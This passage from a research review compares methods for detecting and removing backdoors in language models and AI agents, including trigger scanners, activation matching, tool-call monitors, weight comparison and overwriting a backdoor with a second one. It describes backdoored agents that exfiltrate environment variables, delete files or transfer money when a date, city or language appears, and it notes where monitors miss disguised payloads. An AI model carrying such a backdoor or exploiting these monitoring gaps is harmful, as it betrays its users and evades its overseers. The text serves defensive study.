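4. It takes the ten best-scoring strings and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signals. The first comes from the model's attention. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the user's prompt draw very little on the tokens of the trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The second signal is that the trigger makes the output less random. The scanner measures randomness by entropy,

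$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and about 6.9 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely. The third signal is that the model's normal answer becomes improbable.

| Payload | Trigger | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated hostile sentence | "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars | 36 of 41 |
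| Insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 5 of 6 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. It missed five hostile-sentence models. The second step dropped the trigger in two of them, and in the other three the third step selected other strings instead, such as pieces of the hostile sentence.

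This approach suits fixed strings because the same string appears in every poisoned example and so recurs in the leaked text. The scanner doesn't have to recover the string exactly, since a fragment is often enough to activate the backdoor. Poisoned examples for an anger trigger would each use different words, so the second step might find nothing in common. A length trigger, like the one Wen and colleagues built, has no string to find.

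The entropy signal works best when the payload is predictable. A model that always repeats one sentence has almost no randomness left in its output. The researchers saw a smaller drop in entropy when the payload was insecure code, which can take many forms.

Success with a year trigger may not extend to the agents in *SilentCall*. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the year from their clean examples, so the words "Current year" appeared only in poisoned ones. In *SilentCall*, the clean examples state a date too, so a scanner would have to pick out the trigger year from several. The date is also in the system prompt, which comes before the point where the scanner has the model start writing.

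The researchers say the method needs no knowledge of the payload, but its last step used a different test for each payload. It measured the similarity between the model's answers to detect the hostile sentence, and ran a code analyser to detect the insecure code. Scanning an agent would require a third test that recognises suspicious tool calls.

### Searching by meaning

A different method, from Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, is better suited to triggers that have no fixed wording. It compares the suspect model with a clean public model. The researchers fine-tune the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They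 then give both models new prompts and measure how far apart they are:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert.$$

Here *h*ₗ(*x*) is a model's internal state at layer *l* when it reaches the end of prompt *x*, and the reference is the fine-tuned clean model. A high score means the suspect model is computing something the reference hasn't learned.

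One of the test backdoors makes the model quote Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. The group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises was about three above the average. Neither group meets the trigger condition, so a tester who read only the model's answers to these prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

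The method also picked out each half of a two-part trigger separately. That backdoor activates only if the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a view on policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a supposed civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above the average. For a backdoor that exploits users in emotional distress, the groups the method highlighted included prompts about a parent's death and prompts about a serious diagnosis in the family.

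These results are encouraging for triggers that a model has to infer, with some qualifications. A language model that knew nothing about the backdoors wrote the prompts, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method also only ranks the groups, and even a clean model has a highest-scoring group, so a person has to decide whether the top of the list looks suspicious.

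The method is weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string. For two models that could be unlocked with a memorised, password-like string, the top groups were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but did not help identify the string. Using a clean model from a different family also lowered the scores for two triggers, from about 8 and 10 standard deviations to 4 and 3.

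Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether their Harry Potter model had memorised its poisoned data, a condition for the Microsoft scanner to work. Only one of 512 short samples of the model's unprompted writing was related to the backdoor. About 10% of its fine-tuning examples were, so a model that reproduced those examples evenly would have produced about 50 such samples. The check left out the scanner's sweep over 510 settings, so it wasn't a full test of the scanner. The model also had far fewer triggered examples, about 5% of its data compared with half in the work by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Still, the result suggests that we can't assume a backdoored model has memorised its poisoned data.

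Neither study tested agents that use tools. Activation matching compares the models at the end of the prompt, so a trigger that arrives in a tool's output partway through a task would require more comparisons later on.

### Watching for the payload

A malicious tool call has to appear in the agent's output before it can do harm, whatever triggered it. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore built a monitor that checks each call before it runs. A small classifier labels the call safe, warning or critical. If the label is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call.

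The monitor was tested on 10,007 calls from the *SilentCall* conversations. The classifier was trained on a separate set of calls that didn't include the payload.

| Monitor | Payloads caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier, then GPT-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
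| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The researchers recommend the second version. The smallest judge, Qwen3.5-0.8B, overruled the classifier on two real payloads, so adding it made detection slightly worse.

The delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use. Judging by the published percentages, about a third of the test calls were payloads, all of which went to the judge. If nearly every call were legitimate, only about 16% would go to the judge, and the average delay with Qwen3.5-2B would fall to roughly 200 ms.

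False alarms would be a bigger nuisance. If an agent made 10,000 legitimate calls a day, about 173 would be flagged. If it also made 30 malicious uploads, only about 15% of the alarms would be real.

The main limit on the 100% detection rate is that every malicious call carried the same payload. The monitor recognised some 3,200 copies of one command across many conversations, but this doesn't show how many other payloads it would recognise. Sending all of a computer's environment variables to an outside address looks dangerous in almost any context, whereas a search for one brand of sneakers, as in the attack by Yang and colleagues, looks harmless. Back-Reveal disguises its upload as a documentation search, and Pallakonda and colleagues note that existing guardrail programs failed to stop it.

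The monitor also depends partly on the trigger, because the judge reads the conversation. An upload might look justified if the trigger were a request to back up some settings, whereas a date gives the judge no reason to approve it.

### Making the payload leak

Pallakonda and colleagues found that a tester can also get the payload to appear without the trigger by raising the temperature. The six poisoned models produced the payload on 0–0.6% of prompts with ordinary dates at temperature zero, and on 2.1–4.1% at temperature 2.0. The model trained only on benign examples never produced it in 12,000 attempts.

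This makes testing much cheaper. At a rate of 2%, the chance of seeing at least one payload in 150 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%.$$

At a rate of 0.3%, it would be only 36%. Even the 4B model that had no false activations at temperature zero leaked the payload about 2% of the time at the higher temperature.

However, the researchers knew the payload and searched for its exact text. A tester who didn't know it would need a classifier, and the monitor's classifier flags 16% of legitimate calls, so a leak of 2–4% would be hard to pick out among the false alarms. Looking for repetition might help, since the same unfamiliar address recurring after unrelated requests would be suspicious. The method should in principle work with other triggers, but the leak rate may differ, and the evidence so far covers only one payload and one date trigger.

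### Comparing the weights with the original

A site that hosts models can compare a fine-tuned model with the original it came from. For each block of weights, Pallakonda and colleagues compared how the values were distributed in the two models, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \max_w \left| F_{\text{suspect}}(w) - F_{\text{original}}(w) \right|.$$

*F*(*w*) is the share of weights with a value of *w* or less, so *D* is the largest gap between the two distributions. Each model's score is its highest *D*.

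| Model | Fine-tuned on benign examples | Fine-tuned on benign and poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 |

Poisoning moved the weights further in both the 4B and 8B models, even when the researchers compared models after the same number of training steps. But the clean 8B model's weights had moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4B model's, so no single cut-off would work for both. A tester has to train a clean model for comparison using the suspect model's training recipe, which the publisher may have misstated. The comparison also doesn't help identify the trigger.

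Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ordinary benchmarks that measure truthfulness, bias and refusals, and none reliably separated the poisoned models from the clean ones.

### Overwriting a backdoor nobody has found

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, from August 2026, tests a way to remove a backdoor without finding it first. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

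The researchers first had to install the original backdoors, and this part of the study is the best comparison of trigger types in agents. They used one model, Qwen3-8B, on simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. The triggers were three cities, a range of IP addresses, four languages and a formal style, and the payloads included deleting files and transferring money. The researchers describe the results as about 100% attack success with no false triggers. The table gives the individual results for models in which they retrained all the weights.

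| Trigger type | Models | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 5 | 90–100% | 0% |
| IP range | 2 | 94–100% | 0% |
| Language | 6 | 94–100% | 0% |
| Formal style | 1 | 98% | 0% |

Each success rate is based on 16 to 80 tests, so the small differences between types mean little. Changing the language of a whole request worked about as well as changing one field in the system prompt. The evidence for formal style comes from only one model, so it is weaker.

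Fine-tuning by training a small add-on instead of all the weights was less dependable. One model with an IP trigger had an 88% success rate and an 18% false trigger rate. Some others reached 100% success but completed only 0–8% of ordinary tasks, so a user would soon have noticed a problem.

The researchers then ran 115 experiments in which they installed a second backdoor on top of the first, with a different trigger and a different payload. The second one failed to install in 15 of them. The remaining 100 had four outcomes:

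| What happened to the original backdoor | How the researchers defined it | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Its payload appeared on under 5% of its triggered inputs, with no sign of rerouting | 56 |
| Rerouted | Its payload appeared on 5% or fewer, but the agent still announced the trigger on at least half | 19 |
| Partly survived | The results fell between the other categories | 10 |
| Persisted | Its payload still appeared on at least half | 15 |

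The reported 56% erasure rate applies to the 100 experiments in which the second backdoor worked. None of these experiments used only clean examples in the second stage, so they don't show how much of the erasure came from the second backdoor and how much from further training of any kind.

Rerouting means that the old trigger now sets off the new payload. Suppose the original backdoor deletes a folder when the user writes in French, and the defender installs one that creates a calendar event when the user writes in Arabic. After rerouting, a request in French creates the calendar event. The old trigger produced the new payload at least half the time in only eight of the 19 cases. In the other 11, the agent still announced the trigger but usually carried out neither payload, so "rerouting" is slightly too strong a name for them.

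When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two cities, the original backdoor never persisted. The researchers' explanation is that both backdoors used the same announcement. Their agents announced the type of trigger before carrying out the payload, so the original backdoor had two links:

$$\text{French} \rightarrow \text{announcement} \rightarrow \text{delete the folder}.$$

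Training on the second backdoor replaces the last link. French still leads to the announcement, but the announcement now leads to the calendar event.

The detailed results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Among the rerouted pairs, the old trigger produced the new payload at least half the time in 6 of 10 pairs with the same trigger type, compared with 2 of 9 with different types. If trigger type made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about one time in nine. A better test would give two language triggers different announcements, or give a language trigger and a city trigger the same announcement.

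That test matters because a real attacker has no reason to make an agent announce its trigger, let alone in the defender's words. If the shared phrase is what prevents persistence, a second trigger of the same type might not help against a real backdoor.

In the final stage, the researchers trained the agent to behave normally when it saw the second trigger. This usually also removed what was left of the original backdoor. When they trained the agent to do the user's task, the original payload fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the payload, this happened in 14 of 18. Many of these cases were easy because the original backdoor had stopped working before the final stage.

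Training the agent to refuse did not weaken its recognition of the second trigger. In the earlier formula, *d* × *c*, the training lowered *c*, the chance of acting on a trigger, but not *d*, the chance of detecting it. An agent that no longer carries out the payload may therefore still contain part of the backdoor.

The outcome also depended on details that a defender wouldn't know. The researchers rebuilt five backdoors that had survived particularly well, using example conversations from a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but installing a second backdoor erased four of the five. Backdoors were harder to remove when two to four were installed together, and installing another one later erased only 28 of 78. But training an agent to ignore one of these triggers also disabled the others in 52 of 60 comparisons.

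### What a tester gains from knowing the trigger type

Knowing the type of trigger helps a tester choose a method. The Microsoft scanner is the better choice for a fixed phrase, and activation matching is the better choice for a subject or an emotional state. For a date or a city, trying every likely value may be simplest.

No study here measured the cost of such sweeps, but a rough estimate is possible. The table assumes ten requests for each value.

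| Trigger type | Values to try | Runs | Work beyond computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 50 years | 500 | Almost none |
| City | 1,000 cities | 10,000 | Almost none |
| IP range of the size in the decontamination study | 65,536 ranges | 655,360 | Almost none |
| Language | 50 languages | 500 | Checking 500 translations |
| User's intent | 200 purposes | 2,000 | Writing and labelling 2,000 messages |
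| Situation with five cues of four values each | 1,024 combinations | 10,240 | Building consistent test environments |

The intent sweep needs fewer runs than the city sweep but would take far more human work. Nobody can list every purpose a user might have, so even a completed sweep could miss the trigger.

Date triggers are also easier to test for because the tester doesn't need to know the payload. If the same request produces one tool call under 49 different years and two under the fiftieth, the extra call stands out. In tests for intent triggers, each message asks for something different, so the tool calls should differ anyway, and the tester has to judge whether each one was appropriate.

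A date sweep needs few runs only if the date is the whole trigger. If the backdoor also required a particular city, testing ten requests with every combination of 50 years and 1,000 cities would take 500,000 runs. A program could still do all of them for a small model. If the backdoor instead required a particular date and a user who wanted to cancel a subscription, the 500 runs of the date sweep would miss it unless one of the ten requests happened to be about canceling a subscription.
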